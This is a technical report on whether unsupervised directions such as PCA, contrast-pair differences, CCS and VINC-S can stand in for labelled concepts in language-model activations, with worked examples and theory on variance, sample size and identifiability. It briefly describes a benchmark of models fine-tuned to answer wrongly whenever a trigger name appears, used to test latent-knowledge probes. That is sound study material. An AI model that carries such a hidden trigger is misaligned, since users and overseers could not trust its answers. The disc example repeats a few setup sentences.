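# Unsupervised latent directions as proxies for labelled concepts in constructed datasets

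## Directions, labels and constructed datasets

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and computes with them. For about a decade, researchers have reported that a property of the text that people can name, such as the sentiment of a review or the truth of a statement, often lines up with one direction in the space of these numbers. Sometimes a standard statistical procedure finds that direction without annotated examples, and the direction can then substitute for an annotator's labels, at least on the data it came from. The direction's reliability depends on the model and, to a surprising degree, on how the dataset was constructed.

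*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs of short descriptions of everyday events that crowdworkers had ranked by pleasantness. In one pair, the narrator eats either an apple that looked sweet but turns out sour, or a Tide pod, a capsule of laundry detergent. The crowdworkers ranked the apple as more pleasant. An OpenAI embedding model converted each description into 1,536 numbers. The researchers then computed the single line along which the descriptions differed most, without using the rankings or any other information about pleasantness. The line could have followed the descriptions' length or subject, but position along it matched the crowdworkers' ranking for roughly 74% of the test pairs.

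### One score per text

An *activation* is the vector of numbers that a model computes for an input at a given layer (one of its successive processing stages) and token position. Tokens are the words or word fragments into which the model splits its input text. An *embedding* is an activation that the model's maker provides as the output. A *direction* is a vector w of length one in the same space as the activations. To *project* an activation x onto w, one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products. A 1,536-number activation thus becomes one score.

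The *variance* of the scores is their average squared distance from their mean. It follows from the covariance matrix Σ, which records for every two entries of the activations how far they rise and fall together: the variance along w equals wᵀΣw. The *first principal component* is the direction with the greatest variance:

w* = the unit vector w that maximises wᵀΣw.

The variance has no maximum unless w is restricted to unit length, since doubling w quadruples the variance. With that restriction, calculus shows that the maximizing w must satisfy Σw = λw, so it is an eigenvector of Σ. Each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its eigenvector, so the direction of greatest variance is the eigenvector with the largest λ. Principal component analysis (PCA) returns this direction first, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it, and so on.

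If w solves the formula, so does −w, so PCA finds a line but doesn't determine which end is the pleasant one. Variance also depends on units, so rescaling the embeddings can change which direction comes first. Freire and colleagues rescaled theirs to unit variance before applying PCA.

### Contrast pairs

When the inputs are whole texts, almost anything may dominate the variance. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) limited the possibilities by building *contrast pairs*, which are two inputs that are alike except for an opposite answer. For example, they would turn "Are cats mammals?" into "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activation for each. The two activations differ because the endings differ and also, one hopes, because one text is true and the other false. To remove the effect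 of the ending, the researchers subtracted the dataset's average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for the "No" activations.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that ending in "Yes" adds 5 to a text's position on a single axis and ending in "No" subtracts 5, while being true adds 1 and being false subtracts 1. Half of the questions resemble the one about mammals and half the one about reptiles, so the texts ending in "Yes" average 5 and those ending in "No" average −5.

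| Question | Ending in "Yes" | Ending in "No" | After subtraction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 6 | −6 | 1 and −1 | 2 |
| Are cats reptiles? | 4 | −4 | −1 and 1 | −2 |

Real activations have thousands of axes, and nobody knows in advance which ones matter. *PCA on paired differences* (CRC-TPC in the literature) therefore takes the differences in the last column as full vectors, one per question, and computes their first principal component. It then projects every difference onto that component and splits the questions at zero. If the method works, "Are cats mammals?" falls on the same side as the other questions whose answer is yes. Standard PCA already centres its data, so the subtraction by itself doesn't change the direction, but it does move the zero. Without it, the two differences above would be 12 and 8, both on the same side of zero.

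Why should truth come out on top? EleutherAI, a research group that worked on a successor to the method, gave a partial answer using a textbook identity. If A is the score of the "Yes" version and B that of the "No" version, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The left side is large when both scores vary a lot from question to question and when one goes up as the other goes down. The subject of the question, such as cats, moves A and B in the same direction, so its effect largely cancels, while truth moves them in opposite directions. Burns and colleagues' main method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), does something similar more directly by training a probe to give the two versions confident probabilities that sum to one.

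*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that the subtraction is harmless only when the right answer is "yes" about as often as "no". Suppose nine in ten questions resemble the one about mammals. The averages become 5.8 and −5.8, and the mammal question's difference shrinks from 2 to 0.4, so a little noise can change its sign. The variance that truth contributes falls from 4 to 1.44, and would fall to zero if every answer were yes. This report calls that variance the *salience* of truth in the dataset, though many authors use the word more loosely, for whatever the model seems to represent prominently.

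Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, which requires labels. In the post's experiments on one of these datasets, a set of film reviews, CCS deteriorated considerably once the split reached about 20 to 80. But imbalance does not always do the damage the arithmetic suggests. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained on solutions to school mathematics problems and found the expected drop when all the solutions were correct. When all of them were wrong, CCS and PCA did about as well as on balanced data or better, which surprised the researchers.

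### Where people still choose

"Unsupervised" describes the step in which PCA computes a direction. People make decisions before and after it, often with labels in view.

A *constructed dataset* is one whose items somebody wrote, selected, paired or altered so that chosen concepts vary and others do not. For the event descriptions, crowdworkers wrote and ranked the scenarios, and a separate group ranked them again and threw out the sets on which people substantially disagreed. In the remaining scenarios, pleasantness varies a great deal and in ways people agree about. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that their method benefits from this, and they list the dataset itself among their forms of supervision.

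Pairing is a stronger intervention, as *Contrastive Projection* (2026) shows with two prompts that differ in one word, "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". Subtracting a small language model's internal representation of the second prompt from that of the first brought up words such as "fried" and "crispy", and the reverse subtraction brought up "grooming". The paper describes what such a contrast surfaces as "chosen, not discovered". A single pair reflects every difference between its prompts, intended or not, so the paper recommends averaging over several comparison prompts that share only the intended difference. Large datasets have the same problem if an unintended difference recurs. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, examined COPA, a collection of questions about everyday causes and effects. The strongest contrast separated unhappy answer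 options, such as guests going hungry, from happy ones, such as guests being gracious, although the labels mark which option is more plausible.

The wording around the item can also affect the results. Freire and colleagues tried five templates, from a bare description of the item to a question about how pleasant the item is. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) compared three phrasings that a practitioner might naturally use. They got classifiers of quite different accuracy and saw no principled reason to prefer one phrasing over the others.

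The layer and the token matter at least as much. Schouten and Bloem applied PCA on paired differences to statements about which country a city lies in. The first principal component classified 99% of the statements correctly when the activations came from the token that carries the answer, but only 51% when they came from the full stop immediately after it, with nothing else changed. A researcher who tries several positions and reports the best has used the labels to choose it. Canavan and colleagues chose the layer where CCS performed best on an unmodified version of their mathematics data, which is sensible but still uses labels to select the layer.

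The last step is to choose the sign and the threshold. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) chooses the sign separately for each layer, by majority vote over labelled examples. EleutherAI also used labels. For the event descriptions, Freire and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the single score. With only one input, the regression learns just a sign and a threshold. Burns and colleagues set the threshold at zero and reported results for whichever sign did better on the test set. They also sketched a way to choose the sign without labels, by taking two statements that fell on opposite sides of the threshold and joining them with "and", which must give a false statement, or with "or", which must give a true one. The *difference of means*, the direction from the average activation of one labelled class to that of the other, already has a sign,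 but it needs labels from the start.

### What the choice of sign is worth

Choosing the better sign after the fact sounds innocent, since it uses only one bit of information. It does raise the score of a worthless direction, and one can work out by how much. Suppose that a direction has nothing to do with the concept and classifies each of n test items correctly with probability one half, independently of the others. Its accuracy A has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5/√n. Reversing the sign turns A into 1 − A, so the better of the two is 0.5 + |A − 0.5|. For a roughly normal quantity, the average distance from the mean is √(2/π), about 0.8, times the standard deviation. The expected result is therefore

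0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5/√n = 0.5 + 0.4/√n.

If a direction is unrelated to the label, choosing whichever sign scores better on the test items gives an expected accuracy of about 54% with 100 items and 58% with 25. Most of Burns and colleagues' test sets had 400 items, for which the gain over chance is two percentage points, too little to explain average accuracies around 70%. The gain matters for results around 55%, and it grows when other choices are also made on the test items. For example, if one such direction is taken from each of twenty layers, each is given its better sign on the same 100 items, and only the best result is reported, the expected accuracy is about 61%, assuming the directions' errors are independent. Choosing the layer and sign on separate labelled data removes this gain but still requires labels.

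### Yardsticks

*Accuracy*, the share of items classified correctly, is easy to interpret when the classes are equal in size. When 99% of a set of computer commands are harmless, though, a rule that calls everything harmless scores 99%. Accuracy also depends on the threshold, so a direction can order items very well and still have poor accuracy if the threshold is in the wrong place. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn item with the property scores higher than a randomly drawn item without it, with ties counting half. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ordering has an AUROC of 1. AUROC still depends on the sign chosen for the direction, since reversing the direction turns 0.3 into 0.7.

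The coin-tossing calculation above underestimates how well a direction can score by chance in a real model. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and an arbitrary direction may overlap with a high-variance one that happens to correlate with the labels. For that reason Farquhar and colleagues, and later Canavan and colleagues, also scored probes with random weights. If the experimenters choose the signs of the random directions and the tested direction in the same way, the random probes' scores already include the gain from choosing the sign.

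The upper reference point is a *supervised probe*, a simple classifier trained on the same activations with labels. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, Burns and colleagues obtained 70.1% accuracy with PCA on paired differences and 83.7% with logistic regression, so the unlabelled direction covered about three fifths of the distance from chance to the probe. The probe, which researchers call a ceiling, is only an estimate of one, because a probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred training examples may miss the best linear readout. If the probe also fails, a poor score for the unlabelled direction is weak evidence against PCA, since there may have been no usable direction to find.

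### What it means to stand in for a concept

If a direction passes these tests for pleasantness, the modest claim is that it predicts the labels in the dataset it came from. Held-out test items check only that claim, because the same crowdworkers wrote them under the same instructions as the training items. Any other property that correlates with pleasantness in the training items will usually correlate with it in the test items too.

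A stronger claim is that the direction predicts the concept in new data, where features that happened to accompany the concept in the original dataset are absent or reversed. Burns and colleagues trained CCS on Amazon product reviews and tested it on their other datasets, which included news topics and logical inference questions. Average accuracy was 71.8%, slightly higher than when they trained and tested CCS on the same dataset. However, they recentred the activations separately for each dataset, so anyone using such a direction needs a batch of unlabelled items from the new source before classifying any of them.

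Neither result shows that the model uses the direction. Showing that would require moving an activation along the direction and finding that the model's behaviour changes as it would if the concept changed. Schouten and Bloem distinguish geometrically between the vector needed for classification, which is perpendicular to the boundary between true and false texts, and the vector needed for intervention, which shifts the activation of "Are cats mammals? Yes" to that of "Are cats mammals? No". The two coincide if truth is uncorrelated with every other feature in the data. When another feature is correlated with truth, the boundary tilts and the vectors differ, so a direction can classify texts almost perfectly and still be wrong for intervention. Schouten and Bloem hoped to compute each vector separately from contrast pairs, but their equations gave the same answer for both, and they left the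 problem open.

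## When the largest variation coincides with the labelled concept

Whether the first principal component tracks a concept depends on how much of the dataset's variance comes from that concept. For a concept with two values, this amount depends only on the distance between the two class averages and the relative sizes of the classes. It doesn't depend on the noise around those averages, although the noise determines how well any direction separates the classes. Most of the failures below occur because the concept's variance doesn't reflect this noise.

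### The variance condition

Suppose that a share p of the texts in a dataset is true and the remaining 1 − p is false. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations of the true and false texts, and let δ = μ₁ − μ₀. The overall average is pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀, so the true texts' average lies (1 − p)δ away from it and the false texts' average lies −pδ away. Weighted by the class shares, these displacements contribute

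p(1 − p)²δδᵀ + (1 − p)p²δδᵀ = p(1 − p)δδᵀ

to the covariance matrix. Individual activations also scatter around their class average. If S is the covariance of that scatter, averaged over the two classes, then

Σ = S + p(1 − p)δδᵀ.

If the scatter is equally large in every direction, S favours no direction over another and the first principal component points exactly along δ, however close together the classes are. *Theoretical Analysis for the CommSense Measurement System* (2025) derives this for classes of equal size, where p(1 − p) is ¼. Real activations scatter much more in some directions than in others. The simplest such case is the one in which δ lies along an eigenvector of S. The first component then coincides with δ only if

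(variance of S along δ) + p(1 − p)|δ|² > (largest variance of S at right angles to δ).

The term p(1 − p)|δ|² is the salience of truth in the dataset, and the right-hand side covers every other source of variation. The inequality can fail. Chang (1983), in *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture*, proved that for a mixture of two normal distributions, the principal components with the largest eigenvalues do not necessarily carry the most information about which group an item belongs to.

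### Two concepts in one dataset

A small example with invented numbers shows most of what can happen. Truth is the *target concept*, the one the direction is meant to track. Sentiment is a *competing concept*, another property that varies in the dataset and could dominate the first component instead. True texts are centred at +2 on one axis and false texts at −2. On a second axis, perpendicular to the first, cheerful texts are centred at +3 and gloomy texts at −3. Every direction has noise of variance 1. Half of the texts are true, half are cheerful, and the two properties are independent.

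For truth, |δ| is 4, so the concept contributes ¼ × 16 = 4 to the variance along its axis, and the noise brings the total to 5. For sentiment, the total is ¼ × 36 + 1 = 10. The first component therefore lies along the sentiment axis and classifies truth at chance. The second lies along the truth axis and classifies about 98% of the texts correctly, erring only when the noise exceeds 2 in the wrong direction. A researcher who looked only at the first component might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent truth.

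If only 10% of the texts are gloomy, the factor p(1 − p) drops from 0.25 to 0.09, sentiment contributes 3.24, and the variance along its axis is 4.24. The truth axis now has the largest variance. The order switches when the share of gloomy texts falls below about 13%. The model is unchanged, and a dataset builder could cause the switch without thinking about sentiment.

Imbalance in the target has the opposite effect. A concept present in 1% of the texts must separate its classes five times as widely as a balanced concept to contribute the same variance. Imbalance also moves a threshold of zero away from the midpoint between the classes. If 90% of the texts are true and sentiment doesn't vary, truth still accounts for the largest variation, but centring puts the true texts at +0.4 and the false ones at −3.6. A cut at zero then classifies only 69% of the texts correctly, although the AUROC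 remains above 0.99.

### Correlated concepts

So far truth and sentiment have been independent, which is unusual in text that people write. Let both be balanced again but correlated at 0.5, so that three quarters of the texts are either true and cheerful or false and gloomy. The covariance between the two axes is 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3, and the covariance matrix becomes

| | Truth axis | Sentiment axis |
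|---|---|---|
| Truth axis | 5 | 3 |
| Sentiment axis | 3 | 10 |

The first principal component has an eigenvalue of about 11.4 and lies 25 degrees from the sentiment axis and 65 degrees from the truth axis. It classifies sentiment with 99% accuracy and truth with 76% accuracy, but a perfect sentiment classifier would get 75% on truth. Most of the component's accuracy on truth comes from sentiment, so above-chance accuracy does not show that PCA has found the target concept.

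The second component must be at right angles to the first, so when the first tilts, the second also tilts away from the truth axis, and its accuracy falls from 98% to 78%. Neither component is a good truth classifier, even though the truth axis itself still gives 98% accuracy.

### What labels would change

*Linear discriminant analysis* (LDA) is the standard supervised method for the same problem. It uses labels to compute δ and S, then finds the direction along which the squared distance between the classes is largest relative to the scatter within them:

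maximise (wᵀδ)² / (wᵀSw), which gives w proportional to S⁻¹δ.

PCA's solution can take a similar form. Inserting Σ = S + p(1 − p)δδᵀ into the eigenvalue equation Σw = λw and rearranging gives

w proportional to (λI − S)⁻¹δ,

where I is the identity matrix, provided that w is not at right angles to δ and λ is not itself an eigenvalue of S. Along an eigenvector of S with variance s, LDA multiplies the corresponding part of δ by 1/s, while PCA multiplies it by 1/(λ − s). LDA therefore shrinks the parts of δ that lie in noisy directions, and PCA enlarges them.

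In the correlated example, δ is 4 along the truth axis. It is also 3 along the sentiment axis, because true texts are more often cheerful. Within a class, the variance is 1 along the truth axis and 7.75 along the sentiment axis. LDA turns the pair (4, 3) into (4, 0.39), close to the truth axis. PCA turns it into (0.38, 0.82), mostly sentiment. The difference of means keeps (4, 3). The table gives each direction's accuracy on truth, first in data like the original and then in new data where the correlation is reversed, so true texts are mostly gloomy.

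| Direction | Same correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 76% | 27% |
| Second principal component | 78% | 93% |
| Difference of means | 85% | 57% |
| LDA | 98% | 96% |

The difference of means uses the labels but can still give a poor direction. LDA helps here by discounting directions with high within-class variance. The discount also makes LDA harder to compute, since the within-class covariance matrix S has to be estimated and inverted. With more dimensions than texts, the estimate has no inverse unless it is regularised.

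### Changing the units

Rescaling a single axis can change the order of the principal components, even though rescaling all the activations by the same factor can't. For example, stretching the truth axis by a factor of 1.5 raises its variance from 5 to 11.25, which exceeds sentiment's variance of 10. Any factor above √2 would put truth first. LDA produces the same scores however the axes are scaled, because the change in S compensates for the change in δ.

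A common precaution is to rescale each coordinate to unit variance, as Freire and colleagues did. In the uncorrelated example, this gives truth and sentiment equal variance, so PCA no longer ranks one above the other, but only because each concept has its own coordinate. If the model instead spreads both concepts equally over two coordinates, one holding their sum and the other their difference, each divided by √2, then both coordinates have variance 7.5. Rescaling divides them by the same number, and sentiment still has twice the variance of truth. Concepts in real models usually involve many coordinates, so the effect of rescaling on their order is hard to predict. A stronger step is to *whiten* the data, which gives every direction variance 1, but then PCA can no longer rank directions by variance.

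### Removing what a pair has in common

If the texts also vary in topic, along a third axis with variance 25, noise raises the total variance along that axis to 26, and truth drops to third, behind topic and sentiment. Rebalancing the true and false texts won't help, because truth already contributes as much variance as it can.

The identity Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B) from the previous section shows how much contrast pairs can help. The identity follows from averaging (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab over the questions, where a and b are the deviations of the "Yes" and "No" scores from their averages.

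The topic of a question is the same in both versions, so its covariance is 25 and the variance of the difference is 26 + 26 − 50 = 2, all of it from noise in the two texts. Truth has opposite values in the two versions, so its covariance is −4 and the variance of the difference is 5 + 5 + 8 = 18. For sentiment, the variance of the difference depends on how the pairs were made.

| Feature | Variance in one text | Covariance within pairs | Variance of the difference |
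|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 26 | 25 | 2 |
| Truth | 5 | −4 | 18 |
| Sentiment, same in both versions | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Sentiment, independent in each version | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Sentiment, opposite in the two versions | 10 | −9 | 38 |

If sentiment belongs to the question, pairing removes it and truth comes first. Accuracy is now 99.8%, because pairing doubles the distance between the classes but increases the noise only by a factor of √2. If each answer option has its own sentiment, truth comes second. The last row resembles COPA, where one answer option is often happy and the other unhappy. Pairing amplifies both concepts there, and the larger one still comes first. Even the topic cancels only to the extent that it affects both versions alike. If its effects on the two versions correlate at less than 0.68, what remains of the topic exceeds 18 and truth again no longer comes first.

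EleutherAI used the identity to argue that PCA on paired differences has a better justification than it seems to have. For whole activations, with X⁺ for the "Yes" versions and X⁻ for the "No" versions, the matrix whose leading eigenvector PCA returns is

Cov(X⁺) + Cov(X⁻) − Cov(X⁺, X⁻) − Cov(X⁻, X⁺).

The researchers interpret the first two terms, which reward a wide spread of scores, as representing confidence. They interpret the last two, which reward opposite scores within a pair, as a preference for *negation consistency*, because a logically consistent person who confidently asserts a claim should be unlikely to assert its negation.

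Anything that reverses within pairs is as consistent as truth, so the argument isn't specific to truth. The criterion also doesn't require consistency. In the fourth row of the table, sentiment scores higher than truth despite having no negative covariance, because its variance is large.

Schouten and Bloem proposed to correct for this by comparing the variance of the differences with the variance of the original texts. One of their two formulas divides the first by the second. In the example, truth gets 18/(5 + 5) = 1.8 and independent sentiment gets 20/(10 + 10) = 1, so truth now ranks above independent sentiment. Opposite sentiment still ranks highest, at 1.9. The other formula subtracts instead of dividing, which leaves only the covariance terms. On activations from the final full stop, PCA on paired differences had failed for the city statements, and it also scored no better than 56%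 on two other datasets. Both relative methods scored between 93% and 99% on all three. This pattern would be expected if PCA had picked up a direction with high variance in general, as Schouten and Bloem tentatively suggest.

CCS has this problem too, although it has no explicit variance criterion. Part of its objective rewards confident probabilities, and Schouten and Bloem argued that this pulls the probe towards high-variance directions. When they trained probes on film reviews with only that part of the objective, the probes' average cosine similarity to the first principal component was over 0.5. Probes trained with only the part that encourages the two probabilities to sum to one had almost no overlap with the leading components.

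### The order within a pair

The calculation for truth assumed that "No" is always subtracted from "Yes", so truth contributes +4 to the difference for some questions and −4 for others. Researchers who want a vector for changing a model's behaviour often subtract the unwanted response from the wanted one instead. Truth would then contribute +4 to every difference, and PCA would remove this constant when it centres the data. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, point out that if all pairs differ by the same vector, PCA on the differences has no first component, whereas a simple average of the differences returns the vector. Real differences vary, but not necessarily along the target concept. In Im and Li's plots for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, the wanted and unwanted responses separated along the average difference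 but not along the PCA direction.

The problem has two easy fixes. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025), which looks for a direction from slow to fast reasoning, reverses the subtraction in half of the pairs, so the target's contribution changes sign in those pairs and centring doesn't remove it. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering language models, includes a variant that subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members, which turns a constant difference of 4 into positions of +2 and −2. But both fixes also restore every other constant difference. In the yes/no pairs of Burns and colleagues, either one would bring back the effect of the words "Yes" and "No", which centring had removed.

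### VINC-S

If PCA on paired differences adds up a confidence part and a consistency part, one can also give them different weights. EleutherAI's method VINC-S (variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision) does this and adds two more terms. Each statement appears in several paraphrases, and the first two terms use the average activation over the paraphrases. The four terms are:

- the variance of these averages across statements (confidence);
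- the negative covariance between statements and their negations (consistency);
- a penalty on the variance among paraphrases of the same statement (invariance);
- where labels exist, the variance between the average true and the average false activation (supervision).

Each term in the criterion is a matrix, and the direction that maximises the criterion is the eigenvector of their weighted sum with the largest eigenvalue. Finding it does not require the repeated training runs with random starting points that make CCS unstable. Weighting confidence and consistency equally gives PCA on paired differences, and using only the supervision term gives the difference of means.

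Reweighting can fix one of the failures in the table. With weight α on confidence and γ on consistency, truth scores 10α + 8γ and independent sentiment scores 20α, so truth scores higher once γ exceeds 1.25α. Opposite sentiment scores 20α + 18γ, which is higher than truth at any weights. The invariance term could still help if the paraphrases differ in sentiment, since it would then penalise the sentiment axis but not the truth axis.

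EleutherAI tested the method on the benchmark that Mallen and Belrose (2023) introduced in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. The benchmark consists of twelve datasets and models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. The researchers trained their probes on easier questions in "Alice" prompts, where the models answer truthfully, and tested them on harder questions in "Bob" prompts. With one uniform template for the paraphrases, the best settings reached an average AUROC of 0.648 across all layers, compared with 0.63 for the difference of means and 0.611 for PCA on paired differences.

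These differences are small, and the researchers chose the best settings after trying many combinations, which favours VINC-S. They described the empirical side of the project as largely unsuccessful. Over all layers, the consistency term, which had supplied the theoretical justification, made results worse. The variance term was important, though they had suspected it was useless because it seemed unprincipled. Supervision did no better than variance, and paraphrase invariance may have helped slightly. These results call for caution because the probes used activations from the answer token, while the fine-tuning had targeted the prompt's last token, so the activations were not typical of the fine-tuned models.

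### Too few texts

The calculations so far used the true covariance matrix. In practice, PCA uses the covariance of a sample of n texts, each represented by d numbers. With few texts and many dimensions, the noise variance in some direction can by chance exceed the variance of a real concept.

The standard model for this problem is the *spiked covariance model*. In the version that Nadler (2008) analysed in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, each data point is

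x = uv + σξ,

where v is a fixed vector, u is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and ξ is noise with variance 1 in every direction. A balanced label fits the model if u is +1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. Let β = |v|²/σ² be the ratio of signal variance to noise variance. When n and d are both large, the first component of the sample has a squared cosine with the true direction of

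0 if β ≤ √(d/n), and (β² − d/n) / (β² + βd/n) otherwise.

The threshold √(d/n) is called the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) reports simulations with 500 dimensions and 1,000 samples, where the threshold is about 0.71. In these simulations, an eigenvalue is clearly separate from the others at β = 1.5, but none is at β = 0.5.

If truth takes the values ±2, the noise has variance 1 and there is no competing concept, then β is 4 and n must exceed d/16. Freire and colleagues used embeddings with 1,536 dimensions, for which n must exceed 96 texts. The formula gives the following approximate accuracies on new texts.

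| Number of texts | Squared cosine with the true direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 0.18 | 80% |
| 400 | 0.39 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 95% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 98% |

The necessary n is proportional to 1/β², so it grows increasingly fast as the concept weakens. With concept values of ±1 instead of ±2, the threshold is 1,536 texts. Pairing also lowers the threshold. At ±2, the differences have a signal variance of 16 and a noise variance of 2, so β doubles to 8 and the threshold falls to 24 pairs.

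Noise alone can produce a large first eigenvalue. For 200 texts of pure noise with variance 1 in all 1,536 directions, Nadler's formulas give the first component a sample variance of about 14, far above truth's population variance of 5. Measuring the variance along the same direction in new texts would reveal the problem, because it would be only about 1.

According to *Sparse PCA* (2024), no method can estimate the direction below the threshold if every direction is equally likely. A method can do better only if something is known about the direction, for example that it involves few coordinates. The claim that the sample carries "no information" below the threshold also holds only in the limit. *On the principal components of sample covariance matrices* (Bloemendal, Knowles and colleagues, 2014) showed that the sample's eigenvectors retain some trace of a signal below the threshold, even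 though its eigenvalues do not.

Nadler found a sudden "loss of tracking" in datasets of finite size, though no sharp transition. As the noise grows or the sample shrinks, the largest noise eigenvalue overtakes the signal's, and the first component jumps to a random direction. The formula's thresholds are only a rough guide for language models, because it assumes equal noise in every direction. Where a few directions carry most of the variance, PCA can estimate them from fewer texts than the formula suggests, but the first component then matches the target only if the target carries more variance than the other directions.

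## Why unlabelled data cannot by themselves pick out one concept

In the examples so far, truth and sentiment each had an axis, and the only open question was which axis PCA would return first. Real activations don't come with such axes, so someone who has only the activations must also work out which properties they vary by. Two groups of researchers proved that unlabelled data can leave this undecided, even in unlimited quantity. One proof covers every unsupervised method applied to data generated by several independent factors. The other concerns the loss function of CCS.

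### Rotating two factors

Suppose a program draws discs, and two numbers determine each picture, z₁ for brightness and z₂ for size. The program picks both independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An unsupervised method receives the pictures but not the numbers. Researchers call its output *disentangled* if each factor changes exactly one coordinate, so here one coordinate should follow brightness and another size.

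Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Suppose a program draws discs by picking brightness z₁ and size z₂ independently from a standard normal distribution. Let u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2. Raising u₁ makes the disc brighter and larger, and raising u₂ makes it larger and dimmer. Both numbers have variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½(Var z₂ − Var z₁) = 0. Since they are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent. A second program that picks u₁ and u₂ independently from the same standard normal distribution and converts them back to brightness and size therefore draws the same pictures with the same frequencies. It is impossible to tell from any number of pictures which program drew them, yet an output that is disentangled with respect to one program's variables is entangled with respect to the other's.

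Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem extends beyond the normal distribution. For any two or more independent factors that have a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations f leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every new factor depend on every old one (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere). One such transformation stretches each factor until it is normally distributed, rotates the result, and then undoes the stretching. Rotation alone would change the distribution of two factors that are uniform on a square, for example, because the rotated square covers a different region.

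Part of this was already known. Comon showed in 1994 that *independent component analysis* (ICA) recovers independent factors from a linear mixture if they aren't normally distributed, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that this generally fails for nonlinear mixtures. The new part was the explicit construction of alternatives in which every factor is mixed with every other.

When variances differ, PCA returns definite directions, but only by assuming that they are perpendicular. In the disc example, every direction in the space of the two factors has variance 1, so PCA cannot single one out. In the correlated example of the previous section, truth and sentiment had perpendicular axes. They would give the same covariance matrix if they were independent and truth shifted the activation by ±(2, 1.5) and sentiment by ±(0, 2.6). PCA uses only the covariance matrix, so it returns the same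 first component in both cases. That component matches neither concept's direction in either case.

Two-valued labels have no density, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but they are ambiguous in a similar way. Suppose truth and sentiment are balanced and independent. Then truth is also balanced with and independent of a third property, being "cheerful if true, gloomy if false". So even if we know that the data contain two balanced, independent properties, we can't tell which two they are. We may be able to tell from the geometry of the activations. If the four kinds of text form clusters at the corners of a rectangle, a straight line can separate true from false or cheerful from gloomy, but no straight line can separate the texts that have the third property from those that don't. Considering only straight lines relies on an assumption about how the model arranges its activations, which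 will matter again for CCS.

Locatello and colleagues left open the possibility that unsupervised learning can work on real data, which may have structure that a method can exploit through its *inductive biases*, the preferences that make it choose one solution over others that fit equally well. The biases must lead the method to a particular solution, and that solution must be the intended one for the data. More data cannot replace these biases. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even with infinite data, where simple supervised methods such as nearest-neighbour classifiers would converge on the right answer.

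### Twelve thousand models

Testing whether existing biases are good enough requires data with known factors. dSprites contains 737,280 images of a white square, ellipse or heart, one for every combination of shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. Shapes3D contains 480,000 rendered scenes that vary in the object's shape, size and colour, the colours of the floor and wall, and the viewing angle. Both are extreme examples of constructed datasets, because every combination of factors occurs once, which makes the factors exactly independent, and the labels come from the program that drew the images.

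Locatello and colleagues used these two datasets, two other collections of object images, and three harder versions of dSprites, with random colours, with noise, or with patches of Munch's *The Scream* behind the shape. They trained six kinds of *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers (ten in this study) and reconstructs the image from them. Each kind adds a term to the training objective meant to encourage disentanglement, mostly by making the ten numbers independent. They trained more than 12,000 models, with six strengths for this term and 50 random seeds per setting, and used the labels only to score the results.

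The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and strength setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A lucky seed was often enough for a run with a bad setting to outscore one with a good setting. The methods largely made the numbers uncorrelated when the researchers sampled them from the network's output distribution, but the averages of that distribution, which people normally use as the representation, often stayed correlated. Even removing all correlation would not have been enough to pick out brightness and size in the disc example, because their rotated versions are just as independent.

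The researchers also found no reliable way to tell good models from bad ones without labels. Reconstruction error and similar unsupervised measures showed no consistent relation to disentanglement. The researchers also tried choosing settings on a labelled dataset and using them on another. The chosen setting did at least as well as a random model in 80.7% of trials when only the seed changed, 59.3% when the dataset changed, and 54.9% when both the dataset and the score changed.

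*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), an extended version, added photographs of a robot arm and brought the total to more than 14,000 models. It also shows that the choice of score can reverse the ranking of two models. Two models trained on Shapes3D looked about equally disentangled. They scored 0.66 and 0.33 on a measure that compares the best coordinate for each factor with the second best, but 0.77 and 0.94 on a measure of whether each coordinate is useful for only one factor.

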